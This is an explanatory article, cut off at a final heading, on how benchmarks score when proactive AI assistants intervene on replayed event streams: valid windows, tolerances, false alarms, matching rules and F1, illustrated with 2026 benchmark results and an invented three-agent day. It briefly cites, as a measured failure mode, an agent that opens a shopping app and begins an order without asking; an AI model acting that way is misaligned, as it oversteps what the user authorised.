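# Scoring when a proactive assistant acts: windows, delays, false alarms and rankings on replayed event streams

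## The task: deciding when to act while events arrive

A proactive assistant is a program that offers help before anyone asks for it. Current versions are built on large language models. They read messages, calendars, screens, sensor data or camera images, and they can remind, warn, draft a reply or carry out a task. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) distinguishes proactive assistants from other programs by who chooses when to act. An alarm clock goes off without being asked, but its owner has already set the time. A proactive assistant has to choose the time itself, and it must be able to choose not to act at all.

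The problem is older than language models. Research on mixed-initiative interfaces, where either the person or the program can take the lead, compared acting, asking and doing nothing by their expected benefit and by how much of the user's attention each would take. In 2026, many research groups published benchmarks intended to measure how well an assistant makes this choice.

### Event streams and replay

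An event stream is a time-ordered list of observations that an assistant receives one at a time. On a phone, the events may be notifications. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives a flight cancellation, a payment deadline and a schedule change as examples. In *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) assembled the ProactiveStream benchmark, which has 4,539 events in 17 streams. The events come from activity records of nine people in a physical-activity trial, motion sensors in four homes, and public activity in four code repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss software.

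Two of its records show how little a single event may reveal. One summarises activity in a home between midnight and 00:50, when sensors fired 43 times in the bedroom, bathroom, living room and by the outside door. The right response is to do nothing. The other is a user's comment that a software crash appears when one starts to scroll to the next screen and turns back halfway. A week earlier, a collaborator had asked how to trigger the crash, and the person who reported it could not supply instructions. The annotators therefore marked the comment, which would be ordinary on its own, as a moment to step in, because someone could now test the fault.

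A replay feeds a recorded stream to an agent in order. The agent cannot see later events, and its actions do not change them. In ProactiveStream, the agent starts each stream with an empty memory. For each event, it makes one decision, to intervene or to abstain, based on that event and the ones before it. The event then enters its memory, and the next one arrives. The researchers compare the decisions with the labels after the run, so the agent never sees the labels. *HiMe* (2026), a health-monitoring platform, applies the same principle to wearable data under a frozen clock, so a heart-rate rule can use only samples up to the simulated present.

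A recorded event stream does not change in response to the agent. If an agent sends a reminder at 09:02, the rest of the recording still contains what the person did without one. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also resets its simulated email, calendar and chat apps before each test point and replays the events up to that point, so that nothing the agent did earlier carries over. Replay makes agents easier to compare because they all face the same day. Some environments, such as the *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), instead use simulated users who react.

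### Silence as a choice

An intervention is any moment at which the agent acts or speaks instead of staying silent. A test of timing must allow silence as an answer, and not every test does. Tang and colleagues note in their survey that each of PROBE's 1,000 synthetic office scenarios contains a problem to solve. PROBE can therefore measure whether an agent finds the problem, but not whether it knows when to stay silent. *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prompts ordinary video models once per second of video to decide whether to intervene, and silence is always a valid answer.

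In the survey's formal model, the value of silence includes the option to keep watching and act later. An assistant that holds back a reminder at 08:55 can still give it at 09:05 with more information, but it cannot take back an interruption.

An assistant can thus fail in two opposite ways, which *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a phone benchmark, calls false passivity and unwarranted intervention. Its example of false passivity is an agent that never starts a morning weather routine even though its trigger has occurred. Its example of unwarranted intervention is an agent that opens a shopping app and begins an order without asking.

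Current systems sometimes help too early and sometimes stay silent when they should help. Pei and colleagues had 20 annotators judge 8,000 responses from ten models, and premature help was almost three times as common as belated help. Yet *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) reports that video models trained specially for proactive use tend to become too silent, perhaps because silent examples dominate their training. A model called Gander was an extreme case in *Omni-Life*, a benchmark of everyday assistance by Hong, Shang and colleagues (2026). It stayed silent throughout 99.09% of the videos that called for silence, but delivered only 1.08% of the interventions that the other videos required. A score based on only one kind of failure would rate such a model as either nearly perfect or nearly useless.

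### A snapshot and a stream

The simplest way to test an assistant is to show it one situation and ask whether it should act now. When events arrive in a stream, the right answer holds only for a limited time. If someone has to leave for a clinic by 09:30, a reminder at 09:10 is useful, but the same reminder at 09:40 is useless. A judge who saw only the text could not tell the two reminders apart.

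Hong and colleagues recorded a real instance in which the model MOSS-VL had to watch a video of a lift and report when its door opened. The useful period ran from 18.75 to 21.75 seconds into the video. MOSS-VL correctly reported that the door was open, but at 24.18 seconds, about two and a half seconds too late.

Skill at answering questions about a scene seems to carry over poorly to this task. In the same study, Google's Gemini 3.8 Live answered 78.25% of multiple-choice questions about what the assistant should say, but when it had to follow the videos live and speak unprompted, it made only 3.42% of the required interventions with the right content at the right time. Song and colleagues tested eight configurations, first with the whole video available and then with the same material as it arrived. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.18 for content, 0.06 for timing and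 −0.08 for silence. Eight is a small sample, and a system that can see the whole video has more information than a snapshot provides, but both results are good reasons to measure the live decision directly.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

An opportunity is a labelled occasion in the stream on which the user wants help. Its valid window is the interval in which an intervention counts as timely. Three counts follow:

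- a hit is an opportunity matched by an intervention;
- a miss is an opportunity with none;
- a false alarm is an intervention matched to no opportunity.

Precision is the share of interventions that were hits, and recall is the share of opportunities that were hits:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

An agent can raise recall by acting constantly and precision by acting only when it is sure, so researchers usually combine the two. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either part is low. It simplifies to

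F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

These formulas deliberately leave out correct silences, because counting them can make an agent that never acts look good. Accuracy, the more familiar measure, does count them, since it is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to do nothing. In ProactiveStream, only 729 of the 4,539 events call for action, so an agent that never acts is right 83.9% of the time. In the home streams, the figure is 88.3%. Li and colleagues compared six agents on the home streams, all using the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The best agent found 73.7% of the opportunities and intervened on 10.3% of the events that needed nothing, which gives an accuracy of about 87.8%. An agent that never acts is therefore more accurate than all six, even though its F1 is zero and the best agent's is 58.6%. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised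 the best agent's F1 to 69.3%, but raised its accuracy only to about 91%, about three points above that of an agent that never acts.

Another remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct decisions when help was due and the share when it was not. An assistant that always stays silent therefore scores 50%, however rare the opportunities to help are. *PASK* (2026), which tests assistants on conversations, uses balanced accuracy as its main measure. A third safeguard is to publish the scores of trivial strategies. On InteractionBench's overall scale of 0 to 100, a script that never speaks scores 6.5, while one that always speaks scores 0.0 despite getting 98.8 for timing.

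### One day, three agents

A small invented example shows the arithmetic. The stream runs from 08:00 to 18:00 and contains four opportunities to act. The assistant should remind its user to leave for the clinic. During the appointment, it should let a call from a child's school through Do Not Disturb, the phone setting that mutes calls. Later, it should remind the user to collect a prescription and point out that a meeting has moved. Three agents, named Eager, Cautious and Slow, replay the same day.

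| | Valid window | Eager | Cautious | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave for the clinic | 09:00–09:30 | 09:02 | 09:05 | 09:28 |
| Let the school's call through | 10:20–10:25 | 10:20 | none | 10:24 |
| Collect the prescription | 12:00–13:00 | 12:05 | 12:10 | 12:55 |
| Moved meeting | 15:00–15:20 | 15:01 | none | 15:18 |
| False alarms | | 08:10, 08:55, 10:05, 11:00, 13:40, 14:15, 16:20, 17:30 | none | 11:10, 16:30 |
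| Hits / misses / false alarms | | 4 / 0 / 8 | 2 / 2 / 0 | 4 / 0 / 2 |
| Precision | | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Recall | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| F1 | | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Accuracy would hardly distinguish the agents. If each agent made one decision a minute, 600 in the day, and each miss or false alarm counted as one wrong decision, Cautious and Slow would both score 99.7% and Eager 98.7%. An agent that never acted would score 99.3%, higher than Eager.

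F1 does separate them, and ranks Slow first. But Slow nearly always acts at the last minute. It tells the user to leave for the clinic with two minutes to spare, and lets the school's call through with only one of the five useful minutes left. Eager never acts more than five minutes into a window, but its eight false alarms put it last. F1 doesn't measure when in the window an intervention came, so interventions at 09:02 and 09:28 score the same. It also gives a missed call from the school the same weight as a missed prescription. From the same results, someone who cares about promptness could reasonably prefer Eager, and someone who hates interruptions could prefer Cautious.

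### How current benchmarks pose the task

The 2026 benchmarks use phone and desktop activity, chats, sensor records and video, much of it shot in first person. They score timing in two main ways. Some check one decision by the agent per event or fixed time interval against a label. Others let the agent act at any moment, then match its interventions to windows or labelled times.

*ProAgentBench* belongs to the first group. To build it, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded the computer screens of volunteers, mostly students, once a second for more than 500 hours. They split the recordings into 28,528 events, mainly at the points where the user switched application. The 25.3% of events that involved an AI tool, such as a chatbot, are the positive labels. The model is given the preceding five minutes and has to decide whether assistance is due. AI use is a proxy for needing help, since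 people may want help without opening a chatbot, and may open one when an interruption would have annoyed them.

The researchers picked negative test moments that resemble the positive ones, which removes easy cases such as an idle screen. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about half the test moments are positive. An agent that never acts would therefore have an accuracy of about 50%, rather than the 75% it would get on the full log. An agent that always acts would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. The best F1 from prompting alone was 0.71, only 0.04 higher. Training on real recordings helped more, bringing one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 0.785. Because the test covers only selected moments, it can't measure false alarms per hour, which requires the whole stream.

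In *PROEVENT*, Li, Pan and Wang (2026) use chats instead. They generated 1,249 conversations in which people arrange, change and cancel plans, mixed in irrelevant talk, and divided the conversations into time steps. At each step the agent may add, change or delete entries in the user's timetable, or leave it alone. Two rates measure its timing: how often it acts on steps that require nothing, and how often it does nothing on steps that require a change. GPT-5.1 acted on 24.0% of the steps that required nothing. DeepSeek-V3.2 acted on 96.5% of them and still missed 21.9% of the steps that required a change. People doing the same task acted needlessly on 0% and missed 1.6%. When a prompt told DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason first about whether to respond, its needless actions fell to 26.5% and its missed steps to 8.5%. Much of the overreaction, at least in this model, therefore came from how the task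 was presented.

First-person video appears in both groups. *APM-Bench* (2026) requires the model to choose "silent" or "intervene" for each interval. *ProactEgoMem* (Liao, Kokowski and colleagues, 2026) sends the model the ten most recent frames once per second, then pairs its messages with labelled moments if they are close enough in time and meaning. Hong and colleagues match responses to windows and accept a response only if its content is right and it begins inside the window.

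The two methods score late actions differently. In ProactiveStream, annotators label the first event at which help is reliably possible as "intervene" and later events in the same opportunity as "abstain". An agent that acts one event late therefore gets both a miss and a false alarm for a single intervention, even if the help was still useful. Window matching counts the same intervention as a full hit if the window is still open.

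## The valid window: which moments count as on time

A valid window opens at the first moment an intervention counts as on time and closes at the moment from which it counts as late. Some benchmarks also mark an ideal time inside the window. In their survey, Tang and colleagues recommend recording all three times, then reporting how many seconds each matched intervention fell before or after the ideal time.

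Once an opportunity has an opening and a closing time, a scorer can sort the response to it into one of four classes. *DIVE* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026), a benchmark for assistants that watch, listen and speak at the same time, uses "early", "on time", "late" and "missed". A reply at exactly the closing time counts as late.

A window's boundaries can be hard to set, and moving one by ten minutes can change which agent ranks first, even if the agents act the same way. In the example day, the window for the clinic reminder closes at 09:30 because the user has to leave by then. But a user who needs ten minutes to find shoes and keys has to hear the reminder by 09:20. If the window closes at 09:20, Slow's reminder at 09:28 changes from a hit into a miss and a false alarm, and Slow's F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.60. Cautious stays at 0.67 and takes first place.

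### How benchmarks set the boundaries

The most direct method is to label when help would be useful. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used recordings in which a remote instructor watches someone carry out a task, such as making coffee, and gives spoken guidance. For unrequested help, they labelled three moments: the first sign that help might be needed, the point when the evidence became sufficient, and the last moment at which help would still be useful. The window runs from the first to the third, and the second is the ideal time. When the user asks a question, the window opens as soon as the user stops speaking, which is also the ideal time.

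To test whether scoring with an ideal time improves on using the window alone, three researchers rated how appropriate it would be to deliver each of 79 instructor utterances at six different moments. A simple score that peaked at the ideal time and fell towards the window's boundaries had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with their ratings, compared with 0.65 for a score that only checked whether the moment was inside the window. So some moments inside a window seem better than others, at least to these raters.

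Labels like these depend on annotators' judgement, and language models now do some of the labelling. For one set of recordings, Zhao and colleagues had several models vote on the initial labels, then checked every label by hand. For the other set, they checked about 10% of the labels. Annotators also disagree about when an event starts. In *Streaming Detection of Queried Event Start* (2024), which tests whether a model can report the start of a described event in first-person video, annotators who labelled the same event gave start times with a standard deviation of 5.3 seconds. That is too much disagreement to place a three-second window reliably.

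It takes less work to use something already in the recording as a proxy for need. ProAgentBench uses the moment when someone turned to an AI tool. Some task-guidance benchmarks use the moment when a human instructor spoke, and accept anything from six seconds before it to three seconds after. But the instructor may have spoken late, or stayed silent when help would have been welcome.

Zhao and colleagues compared this fixed nine-second window with their own windows, using the same ratings. They treated a moment as acceptable if its average rating was at least 6 out of 10, then measured how well each type of window separated acceptable moments from unacceptable ones. Their windows had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.788, against 0.713 for the fixed window. Most of the gain came from answers to questions, where the fixed window included replies that would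 have interrupted the user. For unprompted help, the two types of window did about equally well, so the study gives only weak support for individually labelled windows in proactive assistance. Its raters were also researchers rather than the people receiving help.

Finally, a formula can set the window. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark to test detectors of unusual readings in data streams. In each of the benchmark's files, the windows have a combined length of 10% of the file. A rule can also follow from the task. In one *DIVE* task, the model counts repetitions of an exercise aloud, so a response is due whenever a repetition ends.

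Rules work less well when the need for help depends on the person. In one set of recordings used for *FLUID*, people had seen the recipe beforehand and worked mostly on their own, and the instructor needed to speak for only 12.9% of the steps they completed. In the other set, people relied on the instructor throughout, and the figure was 65.9%. A rule that opened a window after every completed step would be wrong for most steps in the first set and about a third in the second.

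The instructor's comment was optional after a further 17.5% of steps in the first set and 12.2% in the second. An encouraging "nice", for example, is welcome but not needed. Zhao and colleagues count a correct, timely comment in such a window as a good intervention, but do not count silence as a miss.

### Tolerance

A tolerance is extra time that a scorer allows before or after the labelled moment or window. One reason to allow it is annotation noise. *Streaming Detection of Queried Event Start* bases its tolerance on how much annotators disagree. A model may be up to one standard deviation early (five seconds) or two standard deviations late (ten seconds). It allows more time after the label partly because the start of an event may not be obvious at once.

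The other common reason is response lag, the time an agent takes to receive an observation, process it and begin to respond. This is a weaker justification than annotation noise. An agent should not lose points for annotation errors in the test, but lag is a property of the agent, and the user has to wait through it. If a lift door has already closed when the assistant announces that it is open, the user has missed the lift, whatever caused the delay.

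Tang and colleagues argue that a fixed tolerance unrelated to what users would accept measures annotation convenience instead of usefulness. A ten-second error hardly matters for a prescription that the user can collect at any time in the next hour. But the useful window in the Omni-Life lift video lasted only three seconds. With a tolerance of ten seconds on each side, a model could get full credit for announcing, nearly ten seconds before that window began, that the door was open.

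Changing the tolerance does not always change the ranking. *StreamGaze* (2025), a benchmark that uses a person's gaze to test video models, compared tolerances of 10, 15 and 20 seconds on either side of the label. Accuracy rose with the tolerance, but the models' ranking stayed the same on both proactive tasks. But the comparison covered only three models, and even the strictest tolerance allowed a 20-second window.

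A small change in tolerance can greatly change how well models appear to work. On the easier level of ProactEgoMem, Liao and colleagues found that most models started 50–80% of their responses on time with a tolerance of one second. The range fell to 20–40% at half a second and 10–30% at a fifth of a second. At the harder level, which they call intervention, it fell from 30–60% to 5–20%.

### P3IBench: perception, prediction and intervention

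*From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* introduces P3IBench, which has 836 labelled response times in 533 tasks. It treats three kinds of help differently:

- **Perception** tasks ask the model to report an event, such as an object disappearing from view. The response is due as soon as the event is reliably recognisable.
- **Prediction** tasks ask for a warning about an emerging danger. In driving videos, annotators label the earliest moment at which a collision risk is reliably identifiable, separately from the collision itself.
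- **Intervention** tasks ask for a reminder, correction or guidance, and have a window with a start and an end. In one video, a shopper approaches the checkout without the tomatoes on the shopping list. A reminder is due between 355 and 365 seconds.

For the intervention tasks, the researchers wrote scripts with deliberate mistakes, filmed people following them, and labelled when a correction would be useful and supported by what the camera had shown. Scripting gives them more control over the windows than existing footage would, though scripted mistakes may be easier to notice than real ones.

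The benchmark has two scores that treat early responses differently. PRS-U assigns each response to the most recent target, and a response before the first target earns nothing. PRS-B assigns each response to the nearest target, so an early response can earn credit for a target that has not yet arrived. On accident warnings, the model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 29.21 on PRS-U and 68.83 on PRS-B. The difference was larger for a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which scored 2.96 on PRS-U and 61.78 on PRS-B after the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of proactive help.

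Almost all of the fine-tuned model's credit therefore depended on whether early warnings counted. It could be reasonable to count them, since a driver may be glad of a warning two seconds before the danger is certain. But the label marks the first moment when the evidence is reliable, so a model that warns earlier may be guessing.

### Omni-Life: strict windows, with content included

Omni-Life, the benchmark by Hong and colleagues, has 400 videos. The assistant should intervene in 290 of them, 555 times in total, and stay silent throughout the other 110. A language model judges the content of each response. The windows have no tolerance, and a correct but late response counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

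The best of twelve configurations, MOSS-VL, handled 4.48% of the 290 videos completely correctly and had an F1 of 7.06%. Four people who took the same test averaged 53.10% of videos completely correct and an F1 of 64.49%. The windows are therefore achievable, but people still missed more than a third of the required interventions, so some of the difficulty probably comes from the windows or the reference answers.

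A second analysis separates timing from content and shows what happened at each of the 555 required interventions (the remaining few per cent are failed sessions and other cases).

| | On time, correct | On time, wrong | Late, correct | Late, wrong | No later reply | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-VL | 5.8% | 10.1% | 2.5% | 8.5% | 66.1% | 7.06% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.4% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 83.8% | 5.45% |
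| Gander | 1.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 93.5% | 2.05% |
| JoyAI | 20.0% | 74.6% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 1.67% |
| AURA | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 1.63% |

AURA and JoyAI responded inside the window for 96.0% and 94.6% of the interventions, respectively, which would look excellent if only timing were scored. They achieved this largely by responding very often. JoyAI's recall and F1 imply about 12,700 responses to the 400 videos, or more than 30 per video. AURA often produced only a timestamp, as it did inside the window for reporting a leak in a video of a leaking ceiling.

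Chen and colleagues instead report timing and content as separate scores. When a video showed someone making a mistake, GPT-Realtime-2.1 responded inside the window every time, but only 65.3% of its responses had acceptable content. Separate scores make it easier to see what needs improving, but they generally do not show how often a response was both correct and on time, which is what the user needs.

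Late responses explain little of the poor performance on Omni-Life. Hong and colleagues extended the end of every window by up to ten seconds and rescored the same outputs. MOSS-VL's late report of the open lift door falls inside the window once the extension reaches five seconds. But at ten seconds, recall rose by only 0.36 to 5.95 percentage points, depending on the model, and at least 93.2% of each model's missed interventions remained missed. Because the start of each window stayed the same, the test does not show how many correct responses came too early.

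### Hard cases

Two windows can overlap. Suppose the user also has to take a tablet between 09:20 and 09:40. A plain chime at 09:25 falls inside both this window and the one for the clinic, so its timing cannot show which reminder it was. A message that names only the clinic can be matched to the clinic window. A message that mentions both is harder to score. Many benchmarks use one-to-one matching, which credits an intervention to only one opportunity, so they record a miss even though the user received both reminders. The Numenta benchmark sometimes combines neighbouring labels into one window. This avoids the false miss, but lets a single alarm cover two separate problems.

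An opportunity can also close and reopen. In one P3IBench video, the model has to report when a pink car disappears from view. The car disappears at 1.967 seconds, returns, and disappears again at 7.5 seconds. Each disappearance is a new target, but the model doesn't have to repeat its report while the car stays out of sight. A response at six seconds counts as a late report of the first disappearance under PRS-U, but as an early report of the second under PRS-B.

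Treating each reopening of the window as a new target works for events, but not always for needs. A user who is on the phone from 12:20 to 12:40 may not want a reminder about the prescription during the call, but still needs only one reminder. If annotators label two opportunities, one before the call and one after, an agent that reminds the user once will get a miss. Labeling one opportunity with a gap in its window is more accurate.

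An agent can learn of some opportunities only after they arise. Li and colleagues explain that in the home streams of ProactiveStream, the agent receives a summary of sensor activity only when the period it covers has ended. For example, it receives the record of activity between midnight and 00:50 at 00:50. If something went wrong at 00:10, a fair window could not open before 00:50. Annotators who know how a recording ends can easily overlook this and open the window too early.

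Zhao and colleagues deal with a related problem by leaving out interventions that depend on information the agent could not have obtained from the video, the conversation or the task instructions. If a benchmark keeps such cases, an agent can score a hit on them only by guessing, which favours agents that act often, such as Eager.

Finally, a window may be shorter than the agent's response time. In one Omni-Life video, the assistant has to count chest presses aloud, and each count has a window of 1.5 seconds. Several of the tested models receive video in one-second chunks, so they may not receive the end of a repetition until a second after it happens, which leaves half a second to count it and respond. In *DIVE*, several open models took more than five seconds on average to respond after the earliest valid moment, which is too long for a 1.5-second window.

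Even with an average delay of 0.83 seconds in *DIVE*, GPT-Realtime-2.1 responded inside the window only 53.77% of the time, and no other model did better. If the user needs each count within 1.5 seconds, the window should stay as it is, because a longer one would give credit for counts that came too late. Reporting scores for the shortest windows separately would show how much of an agent's low score comes from its response time.

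### One wrong window and a change of leader

Windows can also be wrong. A contributor to the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark who posts as markNZed found an incorrect window in one of its recordings from Amazon's cloud servers. markNZed corrected the window and rescored the existing outputs of the top two detectors on the leaderboard. The correction put contextOSE, previously second, ahead of numenta, previously first, by 70.77 to 70.48 on the benchmark's standard settings. markNZed reported the result in *Impact on NAB Scoreboard of correcting label window*, posted on 11 November 2021 on the forum of Numenta, the company behind the benchmark.

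The two detectors were so close that a small change could reverse their order. A lead smaller than the effect of a single window is not good evidence that one detector is better than another. The contributor did not rescore the rest of the leaderboard, and the case does not suggest that one bad label would move a detector from last place to first.

Benchmark makers who have saved the agents' outputs can easily check for this by shifting the boundaries by about as much as their annotators disagree, scoring the outputs again, and seeing whether the ranking holds. In the example day, Slow's ranking would not hold if annotators differed by ten minutes over when the clinic reminder stops being useful.

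## Matching interventions to opportunities

In the example day, it was easy to see which intervention answered which opportunity, because no two windows overlapped and no agent acted twice in the same window. In real streams, an assistant may send the same reminder three times, speak once while two windows are open, or act a few minutes before a window opens. A scorer then needs a matching rule to decide which intervention gets credit for each opportunity and how to treat those left over. Hits, misses and false alarms all depend on this rule, so two benchmarks can score the same behaviour differently.

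### One-to-one matching

Under one-to-one matching, each intervention can answer at most one opportunity, and each opportunity can take at most one intervention. In their survey, Tang and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Connect each intervention to every window it falls in.
2. Choose the largest possible set of connected pairs in which no intervention and no window appears twice.
3. If several sets are equally large, take the one with the least total timing error, which is the sum of the gaps between the interventions and the ideal times of their windows.
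4. Count the pairs as hits, the leftover interventions as false alarms and the leftover windows as misses, then calculate precision, recall and F1 as before.

Suppose again that the clinic window (09:00–09:30) overlaps with a window for taking a tablet (09:20–09:40), with ideal times of 09:10 and 09:30. The assistant chimes at 09:25 and 09:35. A simpler rule might take the chimes in order and match each to the opportunity with the nearest ideal time. It would match the 09:25 chime to the tablet and leave the 09:35 chime unmatched, because the clinic window has closed. That makes one hit, one miss and one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.50. Step 2 instead matches the 09:25 chime to the clinic and the 09:35 chime to the tablet, for two hits and an F1 of 1.00.

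If the chimes came at 09:22 and 09:28, both would fall in both windows, and either pairing would give two hits. Step 3 assigns the earlier chime to the clinic because that makes the total error 14 minutes instead of 26. The tie-break changes the delay reported for each opportunity but never changes precision or recall.

Taking the largest set resolves ambiguous matches in the agent's favor. If the message at 09:25 was about the tablet and the one at 09:35 was about the clinic, matching by time alone would record two hits, although the user heard about the clinic five minutes too late. A benchmark can avoid this by matching an intervention to a window only if the content also fits, as Liao and colleagues do in ProactEgoMem.

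### The double penalty for acting one event late

Scoring each event separately needs no matching, because every decision has its own label. But it causes the double penalty described earlier for ProactiveStream, where help that comes one event late counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Anomaly detection has the same problem. Huet, Navarro and Rossi (2022) point out in *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms* that a detection one reading away from the labelled one adds both a miss and a false alarm.

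The penalty can give an agent a higher score for staying silent than for helping late. Suppose an agent acts on time for two of four opportunities and one event late for the other two. It gets two hits, two misses and two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.50. If it had stayed silent on the last two, it would have had no false alarms and an F1 of 0.67. Window matching would count all four interventions as hits if the windows were still open, for an F1 of 1.00.

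Window matching still applies the double penalty to an intervention that comes after its window has closed. The penalty is easier to defend in that case, because a late clinic reminder, such as one at 09:31, takes the user's attention and comes too late to help.

### Repeated alerts

Eager acted at 08:55 and again at 09:02. Suppose both alerts told the user to leave for the clinic. With the exact window, the 08:55 alert is a false alarm and the 09:02 alert is a hit. With a tolerance of five minutes before the window, both alerts are on time. A scorer that credits the first alert then counts the 08:55 alert as the hit and the 09:02 alert as a duplicate.

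Eager's false-alarm count now depends on whether the scorer ignores duplicates or counts them as false alarms. If it ignores them, Eager has seven false alarms and an F1 of 0.53. If it counts them, Eager has eight and an F1 of 0.50, the same as without the tolerance. Tang and colleagues' procedure would count the duplicate against Eager, since precision divides by all interventions, but it might count the other alert as the hit. With an ideal time of 09:10, the hit would be the 09:02 alert, which is closer.

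A scorer can also count a burst of repeats as one false alarm. If an assistant sends the clinic reminder five times inside the window, the four repeats add no false alarms if the scorer ignores them, four if it counts each one, and one if it groups them. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023), a survey of scoring methods for anomaly detection, describes a measure that groups false alarms close together in time, because an operator has to attend to them only once. That reasoning makes sense in a control room but less sense for a phone that buzzes five times during a meeting, since each buzz can interrupt the user again.

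Whether a repeated alert is a fault also depends on whether the user noticed the first one. A second reminder annoys someone who is already putting on their shoes, but may help someone who missed the first one in the shower. A replay usually doesn't show which case occurred.

### MemoProBench: one correct alert and no other

MemoProBench, the benchmark in *MemoProAgent* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), pairs first-person video clips with a synthetic record of the user's past year. The assistant has to notice when something in the record makes a reminder worthwhile. In one clip, the user is looking at caffeine pills, and the record shows that such pills kept them awake a week earlier. Each clip has only one window. If the object leaves the view and returns more than eight seconds later, the window does not reopen, because the best moment has passed.

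The benchmark reports five measures for these clips:

- **hit:** at least one alert with suitable content came inside the window, whatever else the assistant did;
- **early trigger:** at least one alert came before the window;
- **late trigger:** at least one alert came after the window, with a tolerance of two seconds;
- **over-trigger:** the assistant gave more than one alert;
- **perfect:** the assistant gave exactly one alert, inside the window and with suitable content.

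One clip can count under several of the first four categories. For example, if an assistant gives a correct reminder before, during and after the window, the clip counts as an early trigger, a hit, a late trigger and an over-trigger.

The table shows results for systems that made a decision every two seconds. The first four models used ordinary retrieval, which looks up past events related to the current scene. MemoProAgent, the researchers' own system, adds a filter that lets a memory through only if it seems worth an interruption. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of clips.

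| | Perfect | Hit | Over-trigger | Early | Late | Alerts per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 17.0 | 20.5 | 10.5 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | 10.0 | 15.0 | 11.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8.5 | 33.5 | 49.0 | 48.0 | 20.5 | 3.11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 59.5 | 28.5 | 3.58 |
| MemoProAgent with Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5 | 54.6 | 22.3 | 20.9 | 5.8 | 1.06 |
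| The same after further training | 42.4 | 54.0 | 13.5 | 19.3 | 4.0 | 0.90 |

Among the four models with ordinary retrieval, Qwen had the most hits and the fewest perfect clips. It often gave the right alert at the right time, but usually also gave one at the wrong time. This pattern was stronger in GPT-5.3-Chat when it was given the whole record instead of retrieved parts. It scored a hit in 83.9% of clips, but gave more than one alert in 99.9% and was perfect in none.

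The training penalised a repeated alert as heavily as a mistimed one. It raised the perfect score by almost five points but left hits about the same, so a benchmark that reported only hits would have missed the improvement. A system also needs access to its own earlier messages. When Zeng and colleagues withheld these from MemoProAgent, its perfect score on 150 clips fell from 37.3% to 8.0%.

Another experiment tested how much of the difficulty lies in timing. When GPT-5.3-Chat received the right memory only while the window was open, it was perfect in 96.0% of clips. When it had the same memory throughout the clip, the figure fell to 38.0%. The first result overstates the model's ability, because the sudden arrival of the memory is itself a signal to speak. But the second shows that having the right memory does not ensure that the model speaks at the right time.

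Another 150 clips have no window because the researchers removed the relevant memory from the record. Qwen with ordinary retrieval still spoke in 77.3% of them, and MemoProAgent in 15.3%.

Requiring a perfect score works because each clip is short and has at most one opportunity. Over the whole example day, all three agents would fail this standard, Eager and Slow because of their false alarms and Cautious because of its two misses. On a long stream, a scorer has to count errors, since almost every agent will make some.

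### Matching the first visible text

One-to-one matching also needs a single time for each intervention, but a spoken or written reply lasts for a while. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the moment when the first text of a reply becomes visible. Processing time therefore makes an intervention later, and a reply that starts just inside the window counts as timely even if it finishes outside. The reply's content doesn't affect the matching and is scored separately.

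The researchers replayed 200 videos under two conditions. In one, the system had a specific question, such as what was happening with a white car. In the other, it had only a general role, such as a driving assistant that should give timely information about traffic. Both conditions used the same windows, and any unmatched response counted as a false alarm.

With a specific question, the researchers' own system had an F1 of 42.43% and 0.04 false alarms per minute. The next best, a Claude model, had an F1 of 36.16% and 2.05 false alarms per minute. With only a role, the researchers' system fell to an F1 of 33.45%, with 0.18 false alarms per minute, or about 11 per hour. A video assistant called LiveStar had a similar F1, 31.98%, but 7.65 false alarms per minute, or 459 per hour. Two systems with nearly the same F1 can thus be very different to use, which is a good reason to report false alarms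 separately. Another system, Dispider, had only 0.05 false alarms per minute when given only a role, but like Gander in Omni-Life it missed nearly every opportunity, and its F1 was 1.09%.

The false-alarm figures for the role condition may overstate the number of unhelpful responses. The windows mark answers to the original questions, so if the question was about the white car, a useful warning about a cyclist would count as a false alarm. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an unmatched response may still be helpful.

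In a separate test with 250 questions, they scored only the first response, which had to come within two seconds of the reference time. Their timing model responded on time to 143 questions, early to 71 and late to 10, and did not respond to the other 26. One-to-one matching would let a system recover from an early response by responding again, though the early response would count as a false alarm. If scoring for the clinic reminder had started at 08:50 under the first-response rule, Eager's 08:55 alert would have made it miss the opportunity, whatever it did at 09:02. The first-response rule is fair for an action that the agent cannot undo, such as sending a message to someone else, but harsh for a reminder.

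### Point adjustment and the reward for chance

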